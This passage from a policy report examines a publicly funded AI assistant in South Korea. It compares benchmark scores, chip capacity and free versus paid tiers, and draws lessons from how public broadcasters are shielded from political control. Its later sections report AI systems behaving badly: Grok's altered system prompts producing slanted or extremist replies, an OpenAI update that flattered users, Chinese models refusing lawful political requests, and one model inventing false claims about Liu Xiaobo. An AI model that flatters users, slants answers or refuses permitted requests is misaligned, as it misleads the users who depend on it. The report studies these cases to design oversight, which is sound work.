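|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | 47 | 77% | 71% |
| Solar Open 2 | 37 | 61% | 56% |
| A.X K2 | 35 | 57% | 53% |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 51% | 47% |

SK Telecom's service relies mainly on A.X K2 and uses the other three models in support. The test did not cover KT's and Kakao's main models, and developers may have improved all of them since August. A finished service can also do better than its model because it can search the web or look up government records. The scores still make Bae's claim hard to believe for difficult work, though they don't disprove it.

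Operators may use foreign models for functions that Korean ones handle badly, such as hard reasoning. That could close some of the gap, but the rule that at least half of the service must run on Korean models may limit this. In July officials were considering measuring the shares by output tokens. If an operator sent one request in ten to a foreign model, and each of those answers took ten times as many tokens as an ordinary one, the foreign model would produce 10 of every 19 tokens and the operator would break the rule.

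The four Korean models did much better on a test by the National Information Society Agency, a state body, than on the Artificial Analysis index. The agency's test covered seven areas, including Korean, mathematics, safety and following instructions. The models averaged 13.05 points out of 15, or 87 per cent, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*. Their Artificial Analysis results converted to an average of 9.48 out of 25, or 38 per cent. When 185 members of the public tried the models, they gave the highest rating to LG, whose K-EXAONE 2.0 had the lowest index score.

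Korean models may therefore be close to foreign ones on everyday requests and far behind on hard ones. But the agency's test and the public's ratings compared the Korean models only with each other. The ministry could test Bae's claim by giving residents' real requests to the three services and to paid foreign ones, having the answers rated without showing which service wrote them, and publishing the ratings for each type of task.

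### What an average hides

Suppose residents make 100 requests, of which 80 are simple and 20 are hard. Two assistants handle all the simple requests, but the better one also handles 16 of the hard ones and the cheaper one only 6. The cheaper assistant handles about 90 per cent as many requests overall (86 against 96), but it fails 14 of the hard ones, while the better assistant fails 4. The hard requests may be the ones where people have most to lose, such as an appeal against the loss of a disability benefit.

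Real scores vary by task in the same way. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a harder version of its index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company, scored 36, and the best downloadable models scored 32. One of those, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reached 61 per cent of the leader's score on a coding test but only 21 per cent on a test of scientific research. Few residents need an assistant for scientific research, so these tests exaggerate the difference someone would notice when writing to a landlord.

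A cheaper model can perform almost as well as an expensive one. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55, three points below Claude Opus 5.5, and cost $1.27 per task instead of $10.04. But even a leading model can disappoint. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

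High-scoring models can also be prone to guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest score on the index in November, yet it guessed on 59 per cent of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. For someone asking about a drug dose, an assistant that admits it has no answer is safer than one that gets slightly more questions right but guesses at the rest. A minimum standard should therefore set a separate limit on guessing.

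Naming a model in the contract is also not enough, because operators can choose how much computing it uses on each answer, a setting that developers call effort. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, where it cost about a tenth as much and did slightly worse than Haiku at full effort. An operator under pressure to save money could lower the setting without changing the model name that users see.

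### What "unlimited" would mean

The ministry says the essential functions will be free and have no usage limit. Whether the operators can keep that promise depends on how many tokens their chips can produce. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, estimated the output of 256 Nvidia B200 chips, the number the government planned to give each operator if it chose two.

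According to Nvidia's tests, one chip can produce about 10,000 tokens per second with Llama 3.3, a medium-sized model. At 50 tokens per second for each user, a chip can answer 200 people at once, and 256 chips can answer about 51,000. Nam then assumed that each user asks four questions a day and gets answers of 500 tokens, which makes 2,000 tokens a day. Demand at the busiest time is six times the average, so the chips can run at only a sixth of their capacity over the whole day:

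256 × 10,000 ÷ 6 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 36.9 billion tokens a day

Dividing by 2,000 gives about 18.4 million daily users, but this assumes short answers of 500 tokens. A model that reasons through a problem may write thousands of tokens before it replies, and an agent writes more at every step of a task. The next table multiplies each person's use by 10 for reasoning and by 25 for agents. It also shows the 512 chips that the three operators share this year and the roughly 2,000 in the ministry's plan for 2027.

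| Tokens per user per day | 256 chips | 512 chips | 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (short answers) | 18.4m users | 36.9m | 144m |
| 20,000 (reasoning) | 1.8m | 3.7m | 14.4m |
| 50,000 (agent tasks) | 0.7m | 1.5m | 5.8m |

The 2027 plan could give every resident short answers with ample capacity left over, but it would cover agents for only about one resident in nine. Bae wants to move towards an agent for every citizen from 2027. If all 51 million residents used one this heavily, the service would need about 17,700 chips. At the ministry's rental costs, that would be 1.5 trillion won a year, six times the proposed budget for AI for All.

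These figures are rough. Llama 3.3 uses all of its 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, for every token. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion at a time (서, 2026, *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*). It needs less calculation per token, but it takes several chips to hold it in memory. Only the operators can measure the net effect. They could also serve more agent users by running tasks that can wait, such as filling in a form, at night. If they spread the work perfectly evenly over the day, 2,000 chips could serve 35 million agent users instead of 5.8 million.

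A few heavy users could still take a large share. Someone who kept an agent running all day at 50 tokens per second would use as many tokens as 2,160 people asking four short questions each. If an operator can't limit such users, it will have to ration everyone in less visible ways, with slower replies, shorter answers, a smaller model or less effort. An openly stated cap would be better. The government could guarantee unlimited short answers and a stated number of high-effort ones per month, and require the assistant to tell users when it switches to a weaker model.

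### One tier or several

South Korea's basic tier is free, and operators may charge for extras or fund them with advertising. This keeps the public cost down and lets people who want more pay for it. Operators also need the income. In *무료 AI에서 돈 버는 AI로…'모두의 AI' 사업성 시험대* (윤, 2026), an industry source says that gaining free users and making a profit are separate matters, and that the free service has to lead people to specialised ones.

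An operator that sells upgrades earns more if the free version is a little frustrating. Richer users can pay to escape it, and then they stop complaining. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave a declining service, so it loses the people most likely to fight for it. Lifeline fits this pattern. Its minimum mobile data allowance has stayed at a quarter of the formula's 2021 level, and better-off customers lost nothing. Cost was the stated reason for the freeze, but a freeze that affected most voters would have been harder to renew every year.

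A single high-quality tier for everyone would avoid this, but it would be expensive. If 15 million people each gave the assistant ten tasks a year as demanding as those in Artificial Analysis's index, Claude Opus 5.5 at full effort would cost about $1.5 billion a year. GPT-6.1 Sol would cost $190 million, still slightly more than the whole 2027 budget for AI for All. A single tier also wouldn't stop richer people from leaving to buy ChatGPT.

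They are more likely to stay for things that ChatGPT can't do. Bae said in September that AI for All would fail without a clear difference from foreign services (안, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "외산 AI와 차별화 못하면 '모두의 AI' 실패"*). The most obvious difference is its links to government offices. Rich and poor residents both need certificates and tax advice. If everyone uses the same assistant for these, a lawyer who gets a wrong answer about a tax deadline will complain, and that will also help people who wouldn't know how to complain.

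The fairest compromise is to let people pay for more use but not for better answers on essential matters. Free and paying users would get the same model at the same effort for questions about health, law, tax and benefits. Operators could still sell larger allowances, image and video tools, or services for businesses. They would earn less than if they could charge for more accurate answers, so the state would have to pay more towards the free service.

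The quality floor will matter most after the subsidies end. *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장”* (최, 2026) reports that Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, wants the government to step back once the market can sustain itself. The operators must still keep the essential functions free after that, but they will bear the cost of each free user, and the cheapest way to comply will be to reduce quality. If the ministry writes the floor only into its funding agreements, it will have little power to enforce it once it stops paying, but a floor set in law would still bind the operators.

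## How have public broadcasters been protected from political control?

A government that pays for an AI assistant can influence its answers by threatening its budget, choosing who runs it or writing rules about what it may say. Governments have the same three powers over public broadcasters, and democracies have spent decades trying to limit those powers. The limits have generally lasted longest where politicians could not remove them with an ordinary vote.

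### Who decides how much money there is

German households pay a broadcasting fee of €18.36 a month, whether or not they own a television. It raised about €8.72 billion in 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *Erträge aus Rundfunkbeitrag sinken um 20 Millionen Euro* (2026). Every two years the broadcasters tell a commission called the KEF how much money they expect to need. Its 16 independent experts, one from each state, include auditors and economists. They check whether the plans fit the broadcasters' legal duties and whether the costs are reasonable, but have no say over programmes. They then recommend a fee, which takes effect only if all 16 state parliaments approve it.

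The Federal Constitutional Court gave the recommendations their force. In 1994 it ruled that the states may not use the fee to influence programmes, and may depart from the KEF's figure only for reasons they can defend, mainly that households could not reasonably bear the cost. In 2020 Saxony-Anhalt alone blocked a rise in the fee from €17.50 to €18.36. The Court ruled in 2021 that the state had violated the freedom of broadcasting, and put the rise into effect itself.

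The system has looked weaker since then. In 2024 several states refused to follow the KEF (Jäckel, *Eine kleine Geschichte der Rundfunkjustiz*, 2026), and the broadcasters ARD and ZDF went back to the Court to seek the €18.94 that the KEF had recommended. The KEF has since lowered its figure to €18.64, starting in 2027, but the states have not adopted that either. The Court has postponed its ruling for a second time, to the first quarter of 2027 (SatelliFax, *Bericht*, 2026).

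Based on 2025 income, the missing 58 cents is worth about €275 million a year. Two years of delay have kept roughly €550 million from the broadcasters, although the lower recommendation suggests they may not have needed all of it. States that want to pressure broadcasters can gain a lot just by making them sue. A proposed reform would have let a recommended rise take effect unless states objected, but individual states resisted it.

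In Britain, ministers set the television licence fee, which is £180 a year and goes mostly to the BBC. According to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Lisa Nandy, as culture secretary, told MPs in July that governments had frozen the fee more often than not over the previous 15 years or so, and had made the BBC pay for concessions they granted. The BBC's real income from the fee has fallen by more than 30 per cent in a decade, according to the UK government's *Britain's Story* (2025). Part of that fall comes from households that have stopped paying.

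Nandy has ruled out funding the BBC from general taxation because of the risk of political interference. But a separate fee gives little protection if ministers set the amount. Catherine Johnson, a media professor, argues in *Written evidence submitted by Professor Catherine Johnson* that an independent body should set it. A household fee for an AI assistant would have the same weakness if a minister could freeze the rate.

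In 1967 the US Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) to pass federal money to local radio and television stations, so that politicians would not deal with the stations directly. From the 1970s, Congress also tried to protect broadcasters by approving the money two years ahead. Legislators angry about a programme could then cut only a future budget, and by the time it took effect they might have calmed down or lost their seats.

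The arrangement lasted about 50 years. In July 2025 Congress took back more than $1.1 billion it had already approved, according to CJR's *Inside the Radio Stations Devastated by Public Funding Cuts* (2025). Advance funding was set by ordinary law, so a simple majority in each house could cancel it. In January 2026 the CPB's board voted to dissolve the organisation.

President Trump had first tried to cut the funding by executive order. The national radio network NPR and several stations sued, and they won in March 2026, according to *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* (Folkenflik, 2026). The ruling lets federal agencies fund public stations again if Congress authorises it, but it did not restore the money that Congress had lawfully withdrawn.

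Folkenflik, who reports for NPR, cites a tally of more than 500 layoffs across public media in the year after the cut. One station closed in December 2025, according to *A Year After Defunding* (2026) by Protect My Public Media, a group that campaigns for the funding. Many others did better than they had feared because listeners gave more. Folkenflik describes a station in Evansville, Indiana, that lost about $1.5 million in state and federal money, half its budget. Its members gave just over $1 million, about 40 per cent more than usual, so the extra gifts replaced only about $0.3 million of the loss. The station expects a surplus because it also laid off a fifth of its staff and got grants from a temporary fund.

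South Dakota's public broadcaster lost seven of its 11 journalists at first. It had promised to keep showing the legislature's sessions in full and every high-school varsity game in order to keep its state funding, so it had little left to cut except the newsroom. Its journalism shrank without any politician having to ask for that. An AI assistant could face the same kind of pressure if a ministry protected the assistant's links to government services while cutting everything else.

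### Who appoints the people in charge

A government that only wants different news gains more from choosing a broadcaster's managers than from cutting its budget, because a cut also hurts sport and drama. In 2009 the director-general of ZDF, a German public broadcaster, wanted to keep his editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender. He needed the support of three-fifths of a 14-member administrative council that included serving politicians. Roland Koch, the conservative premier of Hesse, led the opposition. The council split seven to seven, so Brender had to leave.

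Two states then challenged ZDF's structure. In March 2014 the Constitutional Court ruled that politicians, officials and others close to the state may hold no more than a third of the seats on a broadcaster's supervisory bodies. The other members must come from elsewhere, such as churches, unions and sports associations, and governments may not have a decisive say in choosing them.

The one-third limit matters because ZDF's television council elects the director-general by a three-fifths majority. State-linked members used to hold 34 of the council's 77 seats, or 44 per cent, enough to block any candidate if they voted together. They now hold 20 of 60 seats, too few for a veto. Party influence has not disappeared, since members from churches and unions have political sympathies too, and council members have long met in two informal groups, one leaning conservative and the other Social Democratic.

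The British government has more power over the BBC's board. It runs the appointments of the chair and the members for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, who make up five of the ten non-executive members. Richard Sharp resigned as chair in 2023 after an inquiry found that he had failed to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including his involvement in a private loan to Boris Johnson, whose government appointed him.

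Only 43 per cent of the 872,000 respondents to a BBC survey thought the BBC was effective at being independent of government, according to the Media Reform Coalition (2026), a campaign group. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the figure may not match national opinion. The UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026) reports that a committee of MPs called in October for an end to political appointments to the BBC's board.

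South Korea recently reduced the share of public broadcasting directors chosen by politicians. By custom, the president's party had chosen seven of the 11 directors of KBS, the main public broadcaster, and the opposition four. A law passed in August 2025 enlarged the board to 15, of whom parliament nominates six. Staff, a viewers' committee, academic societies and lawyers' associations nominate the rest, and a panel of at least 100 citizens recommends candidates for chief executive. Parliament made similar changes at two other public broadcasters. The conservative opposition objected that unions friendly to the new government would gain power over the news.

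The country has no such barrier for AI for All. The science ministry chose the three operators and will also decide how to divide the computing power among them.

### What due impartiality requires

Rules about content can restrain a broadcaster's own managers as well as the government. Britain's central rule is due impartiality. Ofcom, the communications regulator, applies it to news and to programmes about political controversies and current public policy, on commercial channels as well as the BBC. "Due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme. On a major controversy, a broadcaster must include a wide enough range of significant views and give them proper weight. The rule does not require broadcasters to give every view equal time or present every argument.

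Ofcom's decisions show how this differs from simple balance. In 2018 it found that BBC radio had broken Ofcom's accuracy rule by not doing enough to challenge false statements about climate change by Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor. Including a sceptic for balance did not excuse leaving his errors uncorrected. In 2024 Ofcom fined the channel GB News £100,000 for an hour-long programme in which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, answered an audience's questions. Ofcom objected that neither the presenter nor the audience challenged Sunak enough, and that viewers didn't hear alternative views in that programme or a linked one, but it did not object to giving him an hour. GB News contested the decision.

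Counting minutes of airtime cannot settle such cases, so the rule depends on who applies it. The culture secretary appoints Ofcom's chair, but ministers do not decide individual cases. Ofcom also judges programmes after they are broadcast, whereas approving scripts in advance under the same rule would amount to censorship.

### A charter with an expiry date

The BBC operates under a royal charter, which sets out its purposes and governance. The current charter expires on 31 December 2027, and without a new one the BBC would cease to exist. The BBC must therefore negotiate each renewal with a government that it also has to report on.

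*Matt Brittin*, published by CAMRI, a media research institute at the University of Westminster, reports that Nandy announced this year that she intended to make the BBC's charter permanent. The Media Reform Coalition's *A permanent Charter is not enough to stop government control* (2026) argues that this would achieve little while ministers keep their powers over the charter's terms, appointments and funding. Nandy has said that periodic talks on the BBC's structure and funding would continue, according to Seenit's *BBC Charter Review 2026*. The campaigners have the better argument, because ministers could still freeze the licence fee, as several recent governments have done. A permanent charter would remove the threat of closure, but no recent government has come close to closing the BBC.

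The government received more than 120,000 responses to its consultation and planned to publish firm proposals by the end of 2026. Parliament will then debate a draft BBC charter, which must be in place by the end of 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that he had not decided how to fund the BBC. More than 600,000 people have signed a petition against a reported plan to make users of Netflix and similar services pay the full licence fee, according to *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'* (Hibbs, 2026).

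### Hungary, Poland and Slovakia

In Hungary, the law still required balanced news while public television became what critics called a government mouthpiece. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and used it to fill every seat on the Media Council, the regulator, for nine years. Fidesz's nominees judged complaints about balance, so the rule gave no protection. International election observers found in 2022 that public television's news favoured the government.

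After Viktor Orbán lost Hungary's April 2026 election, the news on M1, the main public news channel, sounded different for two days because the managers responsible for political content had disappeared. By the middle of that week the old tone had returned, according to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament adopts media law, effectively abolishing current public media* (2026). The journalists and the law stayed the same throughout, so the managers evidently made the difference.

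Poland's Law and Justice party won the election of October 2015, and by January 2016 it had passed a law that let the treasury minister hire and fire the heads of public television and radio. Jacek Kurski, a former politician from the party, took over the television company TVP, and more than 200 journalists left or lost their jobs in public media. The party then let a new National Media Council, on which its nominees held the majority, make these appointments. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in December 2016 that the reform had wrongly excluded the broadcasting regulator from appointments, but the government did not restore the regulator's role.

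Slovakia's government took control of the public broadcaster in 2024 by replacing it. The government had already cut the broadcaster's guaranteed funding from 0.17 to 0.12 per cent of national output. In June parliament abolished the company, RTVS, and created a new one, STVR, which ended the director-general's term about three years early. The culture minister picks four of the nine members of the new council, and parliament elects the other five. Parliament had elected the old council too, but only a third of its members changed every two years, so a new majority had to wait to gain control of it. That delay was the main protection against political control, and abolishing RTVS removed it.

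Undoing political control has also raised legal problems. When Law and Justice lost power in Poland in late 2023, its nominees still controlled the National Media Council, and the president, its ally, could veto a new media law. The culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, used company law instead. Exercising the state's rights as shareholder, he dismissed the boards of TVP, Polish Radio and the national news agency, and TVP's news channel went off the air. After the president vetoed funding for public media, Sienkiewicz put the companies into liquidation, which let him choose who ran them. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, which had long criticized TVP under Law and Justice, doubted that he had the legal power to act this way. TVP was still formally in liquidation in 2025.

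Hungary's new government had enough seats to change the law. On 23 June, 11 days after its party submitted the bill, parliament ended the terms of the Media Council and the public media's executives and split the broadcaster from the news agency. The government held no public consultation. *Hungary* (2026), by the International Press Institute, a press freedom group, accepts the reasons for moving quickly but urges proper consultation on a broader bill the government has promised for the autumn.

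In each case, a new government removed the people in charge by changing the institution. A reform that imposes political control can therefore look much like one that restores independence when it happens. A better test of a reform is how many seats the next government could fill under the new rules.

| Body | Seats | Filled by governments, parliaments or parties |
|---|---|---|
| ZDF television council, before the 2014 ruling | 77 | 34 (44%) |
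| ZDF television council, now | 60 | 20 (33%) |
| BBC board, non-executive members | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| KBS board, before 2025 | 11 | 11 (100%) |
| KBS board, under the 2025 law | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| STVR council, Slovakia | 9 | 9 (100%) |
| Independent Public Media Board, Hungary | 9 | 6 (67%) |

Hungary's new board looks poor by this measure and would fail the German test. But the governing party nominates only three of the six political members, and the opposition nominates the other three. If the board decides by simple majority, the governing party's nominees would need two more votes. In Slovakia, by contrast, a governing majority can fill every seat. The president of Hungary's journalists' association still thinks professional members should have the majority, which would protect the board even if government and opposition parties made a deal.

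### The European Media Freedom Act

The European Union's Media Freedom Act now sets minimum standards for these protections. Under its rules on public media, which have applied since August 2025, member states must appoint the heads and board members of public broadcasters through open procedures and for long enough terms, and may dismiss them early only in exceptional cases. Member states must also provide adequate, predictable funding under criteria set in advance, and an independent body or procedure must monitor compliance.

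The Act has hardly been tested. The European Commission opened proceedings against Hungary under it in December 2025, but only by sending a formal letter, and Hungarian voters removed the government four months later. The Act's limit on early dismissal could also protect managers whom a previous government installed for their loyalty. IPI nevertheless judges that the new Hungarian law, which ended such managers' terms early, appears consistent with key parts of the Act.

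The Act probably wouldn't cover a public assistant. It protects services that provide programmes or press publications under someone's editorial responsibility, and an assistant that writes a separate answer for each user does not fit that description well. A European government that wanted these protections for an assistant would have to write them into its own law.

### What predicts independence

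Legal protection seems to help public broadcasters stay independent. Chris Hanretty, a political scientist, compared 36 of them in *Explaining the De Facto Independence of Public Broadcasters* (2010). He measured independence by how often a broadcaster changed its chief and how often the change came soon after a new government took office, a method borrowed from research on central banks. Broadcasters with stronger legal safeguards were more independent by this measure. So were those in countries with a large market for news, which Hanretty connects with a stronger journalistic profession.

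In a later book, *Public Broadcasting and Political Interference* (2011), he compares six European broadcasters in more detail. He argues that professional journalists and clear internal rules helped managers resist politicians, because managers could answer complaints by pointing to a rule.

The measure misses cases where a government keeps a chief who already does what it wants. Politicians who respect broadcasters' independence may also be more likely to write strong laws, so some of the protection attributed to those laws may come from the politicians' own restraint. Hungary and Poland are consistent with this, since their legal safeguards did not stop determined majorities from putting their own people in charge.

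Some viewers notice when political control changes the news. Ruben Durante and Brian Knight studied Italian television news in *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses* (2012). In 2001 a coalition led by Silvio Berlusconi, who owned the main private channels, replaced a centre-left government and gained influence over the public broadcaster, Rai. Durante and Knight measured how long politicians from each side spoke in news programmes before and after the change, and used surveys to see which programmes people watched.

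Public television's news moved to the right compared with private channels. Right-leaning viewers became more likely to watch it, while some left-leaning viewers switched from Rai's main channel to Rai 3, which stayed closer to the left. Trust in public television rose among people on the right and fell among those on the left.

This switching reduced the effect of the change, because some people avoided news that had turned against their side. But it also sorted viewers by politics, and others did not switch. To switch, viewers had to recognise the change and have another channel to go to. Users of a public assistant have plenty of alternatives, but they would find it much harder to recognise a similar change.

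### What an assistant could copy

A funding commission would suit an AI assistant well, though it would have to work faster than the KEF. Computing prices can change a great deal in two years, so the commission could set an amount per user each year and publish its reasoning. That amount should take effect unless parliament votes against it and explains why, so that legislators could not underfund the service by doing nothing. Few countries have a court that would enforce the result as Germany's did in 2021. Without one, a legislature could still cancel the arrangement, as Congress did, but it would have to do so publicly.

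A public assistant would need this protection more than a radio station does. Americans donated to radio stations because they were attached to particular programmes and presenters, and many rural listeners had no close substitute. People who lost a public assistant could immediately switch to the free version of ChatGPT, so few would probably donate to save it.

Germany's one-third limit on state-linked board members could also apply to publicly funded AI. In South Korea, where the operators are private companies, the board should sit between the ministry and the companies, because no government could sensibly fill SK Telecom's own board with representatives of churches and unions. The separate board could choose the operators, divide the computing power among them and approve any rule on political answers. Its members would need staggered terms so that a new government could not replace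 them all at once. In a country like Malta, which buys a finished product, such a board could choose the supplier and negotiate conditions, but it would have little control over the answers.

Due impartiality is a reasonable starting point for a content rule, because it allows an assistant to give more weight to better-supported claims instead of treating all sides as equal. It is unclear whether anyone can measure due impartiality in an assistant. The regulator should be independent of both the ministry and the operator, as Ofcom is of ministers and the BBC, and should judge answers after they are given rather than approve them in advance.

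An AI assistant's answers are harder to check than a broadcaster's programmes. Researchers can time the speakers in a news bulletin, and viewers who disagree about it have heard the same words. An assistant's answer depends on how the user phrased the question, what information it has stored about that user and which version of the model is running that day. Usually only the user and the operator have a copy of the answer.

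If 15 million people each asked a public assistant four questions a day, and one answer in 10,000 had a political slant, about 6,000 people would receive a slanted answer every day. A regulator who read 1,000 randomly chosen answers a day would find about one slanted answer every ten days on average, and might take it for an accident. Even that sample would require reading private conversations about illness and debt.

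A regulator could put its own test questions to an assistant, which it can't do with a news bulletin. It could quickly ask the same question in many different ways and compare the answers with last month's. But KT plans to let its assistant remember the interests of users who consent, and a test account has no personal history. A pensioner or a trade unionist could therefore get a different answer from the one that looked fair to a tester. The regulator could partly address this by checking conversations that users agree to share, although volunteers are unlikely to be typical.

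A broadcaster also has many more people who could expose interference than an AI operator does. A government that wants slanted news needs managers, editors and reporters to produce it every day, and some of them will resign or talk. Telex learned from leaked documents how Orbán's circle dictated the news at Hungary's state news agency. An AI operator could slant millions of answers by adding one sentence to the system prompt, and only a few employees might see it. But that sentence would be in writing, whereas a minister's phone call to an editor may leave no trace. The law could require operators to keep a dated copy of every version of the system prompt, record who approved each change, and give the regulator access to these records.

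## Who can change what the assistant says?

Values enter an assistant through its training data, later training on preferred answers, the model specification, the system prompt, the sources it searches and the filters on its output. Whoever controls any one of these can change what residents read. A log of system prompts would record changes to only one of the six.

### Six points of control

Developers collect most of their training data from the web and remove what they consider worthless or harmful. A model learns attitudes as well as facts from what is left. The Latvian company Tilde, which trained a model for smaller European languages on a publicly funded supercomputer, filtered out Russian state propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state on some subjects, so Russian-language pages on those subjects mostly repeat the official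 position. That is a good reason to filter, but a government could use the same method to remove criticism of itself.

In later training, people or other models compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the preferred kind. This is much faster than training a new model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT that unintentionally caused it to flatter users, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

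A model specification sets out which answers later training should favour. A developer can rewrite it in a day, but the model's behaviour doesn't change until the developer trains the model on the new version or adds the new rule to the system prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their specifications, so outsiders can compare versions, but they still have to test whether a model follows its specification.

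A new system prompt or a change to the search sources takes effect in the next conversation. Many assistants search the web before they answer, and the operator can block a site or rank official pages first without changing the model. Outsiders can also influence these answers by publishing pages for the search to find.

An output filter can remove an answer after the model has started writing it. Early users of DeepSeek's website saw it begin an answer about Tiananmen Square and then replace the answer with an apology.

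The wording of a refusal can hint at its source. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes error messages, canned replies and refusals that the model writes itself. Error messages and canned replies suggest a filter, while a refusal written by the model suggests its training or system prompt. Such a refusal may also just mean that the model doesn't recognise the person in the question.

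| Point of control | Time to change | Visible to outsiders? | Bought subscription | Paid operators | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Months | Only if published | Developer | Each model's developer | Public laboratory |
| Later training | Days to weeks | Only through changed answers | Developer | Each model's developer | Public laboratory |
| Model specification | A day to rewrite, longer to take effect | Yes, if published | Developer | Each model's developer | Public laboratory |
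| System prompt | Minutes | Only if published | Company running the assistant | Operator | Whoever runs the service |
| Search sources | Minutes | Partly, through cited links | Company running the assistant | Operator | Whoever runs the service |
| Output filters | Minutes to hours | Partly, through blocked answers | Company running the assistant | Operator | Whoever runs the service |

As far as the public knows, OpenAI controls all six points in Malta for people who chose ChatGPT. Microsoft controls the last three for Copilot, which runs on models from OpenAI and others.

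South Korea's three operators control their own prompts, searches and filters, but only part of the training. The science ministry directly controls none of the six points, though it can influence the operators through its agreements and funding.

The developers of Apertus, the Swiss public model, published its training data, so critics can search it for what is missing. That openness doesn't extend to the system prompt and filter that an operator can add when running the model for the public. A government that wants to influence a public assistant quickly would go to the operator, regardless of who trained the model.

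### What one instruction did to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed its assistant Grok three times in 2025 in ways it later disowned. Grok answers questions publicly on Musk's social network X, so millions of people could see the results.

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had not asked for approval, and the company removed the instruction.

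Early on 14 May someone changed the prompt again. For several hours Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. A baseball podcast got such an answer when it asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompts, and promised further checks. It also began posting Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code (The Decoder, 2025).

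The third incident happened after xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompt. In July xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the line but later blamed a separate update. For about 16 hours, that update had given Grok other instructions, including one to match the tone of the post it was answering. If that explanation is right, people who read only the published prompt would have missed part of the cause.

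In the same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, had searched for the views of xAI or Musk. It did not need an instruction to consult Musk, because it had inferred whose views might matter.

People noticed these changes because the answers were public and often absurd. A public assistant instructed to mention the government's achievements whenever someone asked about hospital waiting times would give private replies that looked normal. If 5 million people a day each asked four questions, a change that lasted 16 hours would affect about 13 million answers.

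### China's rules and tests

China has gone furthest in using several of these points at once. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the rules that took effect in August 2023. Generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must make sure their training data is lawful, screen outputs, and retrain models to prevent banned content. A service that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it opens. In 2024, 238 services registered.

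A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets numerical thresholds for these duties. A company must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The company must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these, so one that avoids politics altogether would fail. Developers may not train a model on a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful, and filters must use a list of at least 10,000 keywords.

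Officials keep checking models after release. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment account of audits that focused on whether models gave "appropriate" answers to politically sensitive questions. During a 2025 campaign, the regulator reported that companies had become better at blocking political content.

### Refusals in Chinese models

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They took the questions from censored social media events, human rights reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent.

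Instead of refusing to answer, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A reader who knew nothing about Liu could have believed it, whereas a refusal at least shows that information is missing.

The language of the question mattered much less than where the developer was based, and the gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. Both findings suggest that regulation contributed to the gap, though differences in training data could also explain it. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the group released before the 2023 rules. This also suggests that the rules had an effect, but ChatGLM is only one model, and it came out of a university. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals.

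A newer study, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only whether they were set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. The four Chinese models in its main comparison, all recent, refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, 24 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy and 29 per cent of those set in the invented country. Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

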